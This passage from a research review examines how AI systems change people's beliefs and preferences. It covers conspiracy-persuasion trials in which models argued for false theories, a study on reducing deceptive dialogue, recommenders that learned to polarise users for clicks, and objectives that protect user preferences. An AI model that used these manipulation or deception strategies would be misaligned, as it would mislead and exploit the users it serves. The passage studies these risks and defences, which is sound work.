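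Agreement with a policy mixes what people take to be true with what they want, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about belief. Trials on conspiracy theories are more direct, because they ask people how likely a factual claim is to be true. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their 2024 trials in two new experiments with American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the standard version. In the second, with 903, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. The difference between the two groups was 0.88 standard deviations, in line with the 0.79 and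 1.15 of the original trials. In the second experiment, 23.1 per cent of the treated believers ended up thinking the theory more likely false than true, against 1.5 per cent of the control group.

The first experiment also varied the conversation to find out what made belief fall. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the replies, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. When the experimenters told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people rather than persuade them, but still supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, as much as in the standard version.

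That last result bears on whether beliefs are stable in the way protection requires. An AI with no instruction to persuade changed people's beliefs as much as one told to persuade, so removing an agent's incentive to influence beliefs won't stop it from changing them. This is no problem if what the agent says is sound, as models' arguments against conspiracy theories mostly seem to be. But an agent whose objective protects beliefs also gets no reward for being right, and if its answers became less accurate, it could mislead people on the same scale without any incentive to do so.

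### The same methods work for falsehoods

AI can also talk people into false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

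| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are average changes in belief on a scale of 0 to 100. The first three rows come from separate experiments, each with between 814 and 1,092 people. A fourth experiment tested the last three models and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 usually didn't follow the instruction to promote the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear GPT-5.2 promote it.

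On average, GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in the theory by about the same amount unless it had to be accurate, although very large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. This may be partly because they had picked theories they already found half-plausible. Still, an agent trained on ratings like these would not reliably lose reward by misleading people. The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

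The experimenters told these models which side to take, and none of the models had learned to persuade by earning reward for it. So the trials measure how much an AI can change people's beliefs, and whether it would do so unprompted depends on its training. The trials still suggest the tradeoff designers would face. Protecting beliefs removes the incentive for changes like those in the middle column of the table, but also for changes like those in the right-hand column, which are about as large.

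### Paying for accuracy

Instead of protecting beliefs, designers can leave them open and score them for accuracy. In the travel example, they would protect the traveller's taste and the log as before, and subtract a penalty of 20 times the gap between her belief B and the train's true chance of being punctual, 0.8:

score = S + 10×B − 20×|B − 0.8|

| Action | Approval | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
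| Default (B = 0.5) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Inform (B = 0.8) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lie (B = 1) | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Better seat (B = 0.5) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Informing her is now the best single action. Booking the better seat as well brings the score to 12. Silence is no longer neutral, because it leaves her error in place.

If the penalty has weight w, lying scores 12 − 0.2w and informing scores 10, so informing scores higher only if w is above 10. This threshold equals the traveller's preference for punctuality, P = 10, because each extra 0.1 of unjustified confidence raises her approval by 1 and the penalty by 0.1w. The same threshold applies to bad news. If the true chance were 0.3, telling her so would lower her approval by 2 and the penalty by 0.2w, which would raise the agent's score only if w is above 10.

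This is one reason to keep her taste protected while leaving her belief open. With a weight of 12, lying scores 9.6 and informing scores 10. If the assistant could first raise her preference to 16 and get credit for it, lying would score 15.6 and informing 14.8.

Designers can avoid this balancing act by cutting one of the two routes that now lead from her belief to the score. They calculate her approval as if she still held the default belief of 0.5, and use her actual belief only for the penalty:

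score = S + 0.5×10 − w×|B − 0.8|

Informing then scores 7 and lying scores 7 − 0.2w, so informing scores higher at any positive weight w. The assistant's only stake in her beliefs is that they be accurate. This has the usual drawback of a path-specific objective: somebody has to estimate how she would have rated the service if she still held a belief she has since given up.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried a penalty of this general kind on a language model. In their main task, the model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. Another model plays the buyer, and the experimenters estimate its beliefs about the house before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the increase in the buyer's distance from the truth, divided by the number of messages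 the seller sends:

misalignment = (distance after − distance before) / number of messages

A seller who corrects a mistake therefore does better than one who says nothing. Misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.11 for the most successful version trained with reinforcement learning to minimise it. Asking for honesty was less dependable, as a much larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75.

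The trained seller also did worse at its job, with a task reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53. The training method, rather than honesty, may have caused the drop, because a version that the experimenters trained only to maximise task reward also got 0.40. Another version, which learned by imitating a filtered set of conversations, reached a misalignment of 0.25 and kept a task reward of 0.52. The experiment shows that designers can train a model on a listener's accuracy under favourable conditions. Here the listener was a program, and the experimenters had written down the true features of the house.

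### When the designers don't know the truth

Designers often don't know the true chance of an event, but can wait and see whether it happens. They then need some care in choosing the penalty. Let Y be 1 if the train is on time and 0 if it is late. If the true chance is 0.8, a penalty of |B − Y| averages 0.8 − 0.6B, which is lowest when the traveller is certain that the train will be punctual. It would train the assistant to exaggerate. A squared penalty doesn't have this fault, because

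E[ (B − Y)² ] = (B − 0.8)² + 0.16

is lowest at exactly B = 0.8. Statisticians call a rule proper if, like this one, it gives the best expected score to the true probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses proper scoring rules to train language models on the forecasts that readers make after reading their text. The aim is that readers' forecasts should be calibrated, so that things to which they give an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time.

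The squared penalty is very small near the truth, though, so it can't fully outweigh another reason to exaggerate. If the traveller's actual belief still raises her approval, the assistant does best by bringing that belief to B = 0.8 + 5/w. With a weight of w = 50, it would persuade her that the chance is 0.9. Increasing the weight only reduces the exaggeration, while cutting the route from belief to approval eliminates it.

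The 0.16 in the formula is the part of the penalty that comes from the train being unpredictable, and the assistant can remove it by choosing a more predictable train. Once the designers have cut the route to approval, the assistant would book a train that is certain to be late, and say so, over one that is usually on time if the seats were equally good. To prevent this, the designers have to protect the outcome as well or include punctuality in the reward.

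Many questions never resolve in this way, so the designers have to supply the answer themselves. Suppose they wrongly think that the train has a 0.95 chance of being on time. The original formula, with its weight of 20, gives 11.5 for convincing the traveller of this figure and 7 for telling her the truth, so the assistant has an incentive to spread the designers' mistake to every user. If they had protected her belief instead, both messages would have scored 7, and their mistake would not have affected the assistant's incentives.

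### True statements, false impressions

True statements can lead a person to a false belief, and in such cases scoring the belief works better than scoring the text. When GPT-4o was told to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, just 5.9 per cent of its claims were clearly false, yet people's belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. Without that instruction, belief rose by 11.9 points. The difference arose partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory, but the instruction also made it less persuasive when it argued in favour. The remaining effect came mostly from suggestive facts presented without their context. A fact-checker would find little to object to in these conversations, while a penalty on the listener's final belief would apply to the whole shift.

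People's judgements of deception support the same conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with the number of false statements. However, they also correlated at 0.74 with how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, so in these dialogues most of the agreement came from measuring belief change, and less from comparing beliefs with the truth.

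Scoring only the final belief has the opposite weakness, because it also rewards false statements that lead to a true conclusion. In the first of the experiments where the AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories, 11.8 per cent of its claims against them were false, and Costello and colleagues still found that belief in the theories fell by 12.1 points. A penalty on belief in the theory would have rewarded the false claims along with the sound arguments. Designers can also check the statements, or score more of the listener's beliefs, but they need a way to measure each belief and a correct answer to compare it with. The seller in the house-showing task was scored on five features, and a seller trained this way could still mislead a buyer about damp if damp wasn't one of them.

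Disputed matters may have no correct answer to put in the formula. The policy stances in the persuasion experiments, for example, have no value that could replace the 0.8. To score agreement with such a stance for accuracy, designers would have to pick a side, and they would be training an unusually persuasive agent to bring users over to it. Protecting the stance is safer. Designers could still score related factual beliefs, such as how many people immigrate each year, so that the agent keeps its incentive to inform people about those.

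Protected beliefs are harder to separate from other beliefs in people's heads than in a graph. Costello and colleagues found, in an exploratory analysis, that an AI which changed someone's belief in one conspiracy theory also shifted their belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned. Similarly, an agent rewarded for correcting facts about immigration will probably change some users' views on immigration policy, even if the designers have protected those views so that the agent gains nothing from changing them.

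## What does protecting preferences block?

Protecting preferences removes a recommender's reward for changing its users until they like what is easy to supply. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why changing users might increase that reward. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with a strong taste for something engage more than people with a mild one. Everitt and colleagues add that emotional users' clicks might be easier to predict, so a recommender might gain by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

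Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish two ways a recommender can change its audience. It can alter the interests of its existing users, or it can alter who uses the service, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Protecting preferences doesn't prevent the second kind of change, because a recommender that gains nothing by making its users more extreme can still gain by replacing them with people who are already extreme.

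### Polarising users now to please them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" as a recommender shifting people's opinions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. The recommender can't observe those opinions directly. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article about federal politics is more likely to interest Alice. The recommender can still increase engagement by changing people's interests without having a model of them, because it only has to find that some sequences of recommendations get more clicks than others.

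Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a trained recommender exploits user tampering. They compare it with a recommender trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. If the two would show different things in some situation, the real recommender is exploiting user tampering.

They then built a small simulation that contains such an opportunity. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

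| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a partisan user gets an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles goes up, to a maximum of 0.75. This crudely models a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with basic Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Companies mostly use versions with large neural networks, but the basic form provably converges on the best policy, so it wouldn't end up with a harmless policy if a manipulative one earned more reward.

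The trained recommender handled left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. For most of the second quarter it showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, when the users had moved further to the left, it showed mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, recommendations close to their original tastes. The same phases appeared with new users who weren't part of the training.

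By a rough estimate, the detour can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so showing them for a quarter of the session loses a little over 2 clicks. If those articles raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing content from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, the last 15 recommendations get about 5 extra clicks.

Suppose the designers protect the user's preferences by scoring each recommendation with the click chances held at their current values. A right-wing article then scores 0.1, with no credit for later clicks, while a left-wing article scores 0.4. The recommender no longer benefits from the second phase, but it still benefits from the first, because finding out what a user likes helps it serve them.

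Protecting preferences might not have reduced clicks by much in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. They compared their recommender with a simple rule that chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The rule earned a similar reward, although its random choices would have polarised some users by chance. They found the result more worrying because of this, since training kept converging on the polarising policy when a much less manipulative one was almost as good. But they wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm will find such an opportunity if it exists, but not how often one exists with real users.

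### Freezing a model of the user

One way to protect preferences is to stop rewarding the recommender for real clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, where the model represents the user's opinions from before the recommender began its work. The graph then has these routes:

posts → predicted clicks

original opinions → model of the user → predicted clicks

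posts → later opinions

The third route stops before it reaches the reward, so by the path criterion the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. It still has one on predicted clicks, and so has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user. Farquhar and colleagues classify this frozen preference model as a path-specific objective with a fixed-value default.

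In the earlier example of the balanced and polarising posts, a good frozen model would predict 5 clicks tomorrow whichever post the recommender showed today, so the recommender would get no extra reward for making the user angry.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this depends on where the model came from. Suppose the designers fit it to last year's click records, in which people who saw the polarising post clicked 9 times the next day and people who saw the balanced post clicked 5 times. A model that learns from whole sequences of posts will then predict 9 clicks for the day after a polarising post, so that post scores 13 again, as it did with real clicks. The recommender can't alter the model, and its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the real user, but it again has an incentive to show the polarising post.

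The graph above doesn't reveal the problem because it only shows how variables affect one another once the reward is in place. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which represents how the variable responds to its causes. They can then ask whether the recommender would adopt a different policy if people reacted differently to the posts they saw and the whole system were trained again.

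If predicted clicks come from a model fitted to past clicks, the recommender would adapt to a change in how people react, because different reactions would change the click records and therefore the formula for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. They conclude that designers can trust an analysis based on the ordinary graph only when no mechanism depends on another, except for the agent's own way of deciding.

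Everitt and Farquhar both co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, which lists the paper on path-specific objectives among those whose graphical reasoning the example calls into question. The objection is also partly about an ambiguity over which kind of model is meant. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts, and Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt's group probably meant a different kind of model from the usual one. But a company that trained a model on the data it already has would get the usual kind.

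Influence on users does affect the data that working platforms later learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign was temporary, but the recommender learned from the behaviour it produced, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Anyone who fitted a fixed model of users' original tastes to the platform's later records would have unintentionally included the campaign's effects, although nobody in the experiment was trying to build such a model.

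Better training data would answer the objection. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it individually. In the example, such a model would learn that the balanced post gets 5 clicks and the polarising one 4, but not what people did the day after. This is difficult on a platform where nearly everyone has already seen years of recommendations. Designers could instead leave earlier posts out of the model's inputs, so that today's post can't raise tomorrow's prediction. That removes the direct credit for making people angry, but the model would still learn what people like from users whom past recommendations had already changed.

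Designers who have a simulator can also test for this problem. They would change how simulated users react to influence, keep their first response to each post the same, collect new click records, refit the model and retrain the recommender. If the policy changes, the reward contains some information about influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition uses a similar comparison but switches the influence off altogether. Both versions require a believable account of how people react to what they see, which designers may have hoped to do without.

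### What happened when preferences were protected

Farquhar and colleagues tested protection in a recommender simulation taken from Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, a small neural network picks articles for 10 users and earns 1 point for each click. User types that click on what they get become more loyal, so they turn up more often. Every user type also becomes more interested in whatever kind of article the network shows it.

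The networks train to predict clicks, and every 10 steps a selection procedure replaces the least successful networks with copies of the most successful. This copying creates much of the incentive to change users. A network whose users have become predictable gets more clicks, so the procedure is more likely to copy it, even if its own training never rewarded it for making them predictable.

The experimenters declared preferences delicate but not loyalty, reasoning that a recommender shouldn't try to change people's tastes but may fairly win their loyalty by serving them well. They then changed the selection score to count the clicks users would have made if their preferences had followed a default course. They tried all three kinds of default: a fixed value, which was each user type's starting preferences; a trusted policy, which recommended articles at random; and a rule under which each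 user type's favourite kind of article became slightly more popular at every step.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the random-policy default did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy hardly changed, and the extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Loyalty, which the agent was still allowed to influence to earn reward, shifted as much as before.

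A good deal of drift remained. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because people in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing people their favourite topics. Protection removes the extra drift that comes from selecting networks for their effect on users, but not the drift from giving people what they already like. Preferences in this simulation aren't stable, and Farquhar and colleagues present the simulation partly as a warning about that. They also couldn't say how much drift would have been right, because they had no account of how a recommender should treat users' preferences.

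"Preference" is used loosely here to mean a user type's chance of clicking on a type of article. Krueger and colleagues modelled its growth on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a false story more credible if they have seen it before, so some of what the experimenters protected was closer to belief. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably. These simulations show what happens when designers protect a tendency to click, whatever causes it.

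The decision to let the recommender build loyalty also deserves more suspicion than it gets. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a single type of user typically made up almost the entire audience after a few hundred steps. The recommender could have given good service to the people who stayed, but it could equally have driven away everyone whose behavior it predicted poorly, and the designers' decision permits both.

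### Moving recommenders between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, context-swapping. They train several recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the environment, and move every recommender to a different copy at each step. If one makes its users more predictable, the next recommender moved to that copy gets the benefit.

The experimenters first tried this on a simpler problem in which an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that trains only on its current reward ought to defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did. When the experimenters added a selection procedure like the one in the recommender simulation, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation is harmless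 in this game, but it represents giving up immediate reward to change the future, which could include changing users. Context-swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

In the recommender simulation, context-swapping did not work. Farquhar and colleagues compare the method with a path-specific objective and give two reasons for the failure. A recommender returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so it can still collect some of the benefit of its earlier influence. The copies also diverge over time, so the users in one no longer reliably show how the users in another would have developed. When Farquhar and colleagues ran the method, it slowed learning at first, which made the preference drift look small. Later it improved the networks'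 accuracy, and preferences drifted more.

The game shows why training a recommender only on the next click may not protect users' preferences. Such training gives the recommender no direct incentive to change its users, but a company that keeps whichever version had the best engagement over the past month is also selecting for engagement, and it would have to use the protected score there as well. Short-sighted training can fail even without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that counted only its current reward settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because an agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, it tends to receive high rewards when it cooperates, and it learns to credit the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

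The incentive also seems to matter more for better recommenders. In the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, selection increased the drift only among networks that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Among less accurate networks, selection was associated with less drift.

### Estimating the shift and penalising it

A penalty can reduce the preference drift that remains under protection, but it makes the recommender's objective depend on where people's tastes end up. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, even a recommender that optimized only for the next choice shifted its users' preferences, and its recommendations scored 1.99 by their original preferences. Adding the two extra scores, for original preferences and for preferences under a random recommender, raised this to 3.61.

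To calculate the penalty, Carroll and colleagues had to estimate how a recommender would change people before it was deployed. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's present preferences from their past choices, and a fixed formula uses those preferences to calculate the probability that the user will choose each item next. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. To test a new recommender, they let it make suggestions to the network, added each predicted choice to the history, and repeated this.

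The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of 10 choices each. Its forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly, so a designer using them would have chosen the right one, but they made the manipulative recommender look about twice as good as it was. For that recommender, trained without the extra scores on these simulated choices, the network forecast a total of 7.17 across the three measures, and the true total was 3.36. For the recommender trained with the extra scores, it forecast 15.15, and the true total was 15.52.

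This network has to learn how people react to influence because its purpose is to forecast those reactions. The frozen preference model has to leave them out, because any reaction it includes can become a source of reward. A designer who wants to use a trusted policy as the default must first estimate how preferences would have developed under that policy, then predict what someone with those preferences would click on. Carroll and colleagues' method separates these two steps, as long as the formula linking preferences to choices is right. When they tested it with a wrong formula, the estimates were still fairly accurate. The error also made the network worse at predicting choices, which designers could notice even though they can't observe real users' preferences.

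### More recent evidence about people's tastes

These simulations appeared between 2020 and 2023, and in each the experimenters wrote the rule by which tastes change. More recent studies help to judge whether such rules are realistic, though the ones described here don't test an objective that protects preferences. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models play the users. The experimenters had 50 of these simulated users browse a service that recommended only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films along the way. The simulated users tended to rate those two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and to rate most dissimilar genres lower. This matches the rule in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues. It is weak evidence about people, because the models may be repeating claims from their training data about how repeated exposure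 affects taste.

Studies of real users often disagree about whether recommendations make people's consumption more or less varied, according to the review in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025). Experiments on real platforms depend on what the platform allows and tend to be short, so they are likely to miss slow changes in taste.

Laboratory experiments can at least show whether a recommendation changes how much someone likes a thing. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people heard songs along with a system's prediction of whether they would like them. The system was right 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time, and people trusted it more when it was more accurate. The predictions shifted their preferences among the songs, particularly when they trusted the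 system. Predictions from the 20 per cent system tended to have the opposite effect on how much people expected to enjoy a song, so that a prediction of dislike raised their expectations. A recommender that serves people well may therefore have more influence over their tastes than a poor one, even if its objective does not reward it for using that influence.

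## What help is lost when preferences are protected, and can some be allowed?

Protecting a person's preferences removes an agent's reward for any help that works by changing what the person wants. A therapist tries to change a patient's harmful way of thinking, and a teacher hopes that a pupil who finds poetry dull will come to enjoy it. People also seek out such changes. Someone giving up sugar would like to crave it less. *SteerEval* (2026), which tests how well users can direct recommender systems, lists long-term personal goals and escape from filter bubbles among users' reasons for wanting that control.

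*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries earns more reward than encouraging good habits, and Alice ends up content with unhealthy food. If the designers protect Alice's preferences, the assistant earns no reward for soothing her. It can still earn reward by finding healthy meals that suit her present tastes, but not by teaching her to enjoy vegetables.

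### A model in which people change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues wanted to know which version of a person an agent should try to please when the person can change. The standard model of reinforcement learning has a single reward function, which scores every action in every situation. Their model has a separate reward function, R_θ, for each state of mind θ the person could be in. A state of mind covers everything that affects the person's judgement of the agent, including their beliefs, their moods and how much they value an outcome. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so its score depends on which version of the person does the scoring.

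In their main example, an agent decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his usual self. The two versions of Bob score the agent's actions like this:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step counts for the score Bob gives it at the time, which is roughly how a recommender earns reward from clicks. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30. Showing him the content every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob has his usual preferences only at the first step. Any agent that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

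A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates nudges 100, including nudges at times when she is tired and doesn't want them.

In the third example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each further step of it at −10.

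The best policy in each example depends on whose judgement the designers use:

| Whose judgement scores each step | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at that moment | show content | nudge | leave alone |
| The person at the end | show content | nudge | encourage until the last step |
| The person at the start | leave alone | leave alone | encourage |
| The person they would have been anyway | leave alone | leave alone | encourage |
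| The person at that moment, with no shift allowed | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| Every possible version, compared with inaction | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

The columns for Bob and Diana match because the two cases are mathematically identical. A rule that uses only the scores and how people change can't both protect Bob from the conspiracy content and get Diana off the sofa.

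One objection is that the numbers must be wrong, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, his usual self should object more strongly the longer the change would last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that conspiracy-minded Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two selves would keep raising their scores in turn. Still, the numbers are invented, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

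They also consider two other objectives. Designers could pick one version of the person as the authority, which works if they pick well but requires the ethical judgement they hoped to avoid. Or they could make the agent look only one step ahead. That spares usual Bob, but a short horizon is harder to achieve than it sounds. A recommender may choose each video by its predicted effect on viewing time over the whole session, then retrain on the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that, if its predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

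### Judging by the preferences a person started with

A frozen preference model protects Bob if the designers measured him before he saw any conspiracy content. If they measured him after months on a platform that had already changed him, showing the content scores 100 and leaving him alone scores −100. The agent therefore keeps showing it, although Bob would have returned to his usual self without it. This is preference lock-in, in which an agent entrenches the preferences a person had at the time of measurement. The term comes from worries about AI freezing the values of a whole society, but here it applies to one person.

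Suppose a friend then talks Bob out of his conspiracy theories. An agent that relies on the old measurement will draw him back into them. An agent that measures him afresh at every decision, like the one in the ice-cream example, will find usual Bob and leave him alone. But measuring afresh doesn't free him from the theories while the agent is still showing him the content, because the agent finds the same conspiracy-minded Bob each time.

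Lock-in is particularly damaging in therapy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie approves of and then trains on simulated conversations to earn that approval. If Charlie approved of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

In these cases the agent entrenches preferences as a side effect, but it can also have an incentive to entrench them. In a cooking game, a player starts out caring only about the score and about delivering plates, and she comes to prefer whichever job she does. Putting one onion into a pot would make her care equally about onions and plates. Even if her starting preferences determine a robot partner's reward, the robot gains by blocking her way to the onions, because her new preferences might lead her to deliver fewer plates. A full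 path-specific objective would remove this incentive.

Derek's assistant is rewarded according to his starting preferences. Derek is ambitious at first and values being a poet, so the assistant makes him one, and it keeps encouraging him after the experience has led him to reject those preferences and hate being a poet. By the narrower definition, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences, because it gains from the poetry and not from the change in his preferences, yet Derek is still miserable. If the designers updated the preferences used in the reward at every decision, the assistant would stop encouraging him once he was unhappy, but by then it would already have talked him into becoming a poet.

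### Judging by the preferences a person would have had anyway

Designers can reduce lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then without the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call these natural shifts. In their notation, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the agent's action, and P is the probability that the person would be in state of mind θ at that step if the agent had done nothing. An assistant for a child could then follow the tastes that she would grow into anyway.

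They put the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and his co-authors in this class, although they call such matches informal. The match is closest when the default is a trusted policy of doing nothing. A fixed-value default is closer to judging people by their starting preferences.

This kind of objective does not reward an agent for helping people develop better preferences than they would have had without it. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer, so it scores each nudge at −100 and never gives one. If Charlie has no other source of help, the chatbot has no more reason to free him from his unhealthy thoughts than it had under the frozen model. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so it still pushes him into poetry.

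Protection can also remove a useful deterrent, since an agent that gets no credit for improving someone's state of mind gets no penalty for damaging it either. In another example from the same paper, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. Under the ordinary objective, a recommender that plans far enough ahead mostly shows news to avoid that loss. If the designers score every step as if the user had never become disillusioned, the recommender shows clickbait.

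### Letting every version of the person object

Designers could forbid the agent from shifting preferences at all. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalise this as maximising the person's satisfaction at each moment, using only policies under which the person's state of mind develops exactly as it would have without the agent. In the examples of Bob, Diana and Derek, the only policy that qualifies is inaction. A real assistant would have little more freedom, because almost anything useful it does over several months will affect what its user wants.

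Their own proposal allows influence that is "unambiguously desirable". A policy π passes the test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score when the person in state of mind θ judges the whole course of events, and a state of mind is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

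This rule helps Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and could be persuaded by an assistant to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career he or she ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. Encouraging either career therefore passes the test, while doing nothing fails it.

Bob's case comes out differently. Over three steps, the totals are:

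| Who judges all three steps | Leave Bob alone | Show the content each time |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob | −300 | 300 |

Usual Bob objects to the content, so the agent leaves him alone. By the same reasoning, the agent can't use any nudge to help Diana, because one version of her, tired Diana, objects.

Philosophers who write about nudging have proposed weaker tests. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. This test would allow Diana's nudges, but also Bob's conversion, since he is delighted with it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replies that people should agree both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his test to long sequences of actions and to every version of the person that the agent could bring about.

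This extension makes inaction more likely because it gives a veto to versions of the person that only manipulation could produce. For example, conspiracy-minded Bob could block an assistant that would teach usual Bob to check his sources, even if Bob had never seen any conspiracy content. A more persuasive agent can produce more states of mind, so more vetoes are possible.

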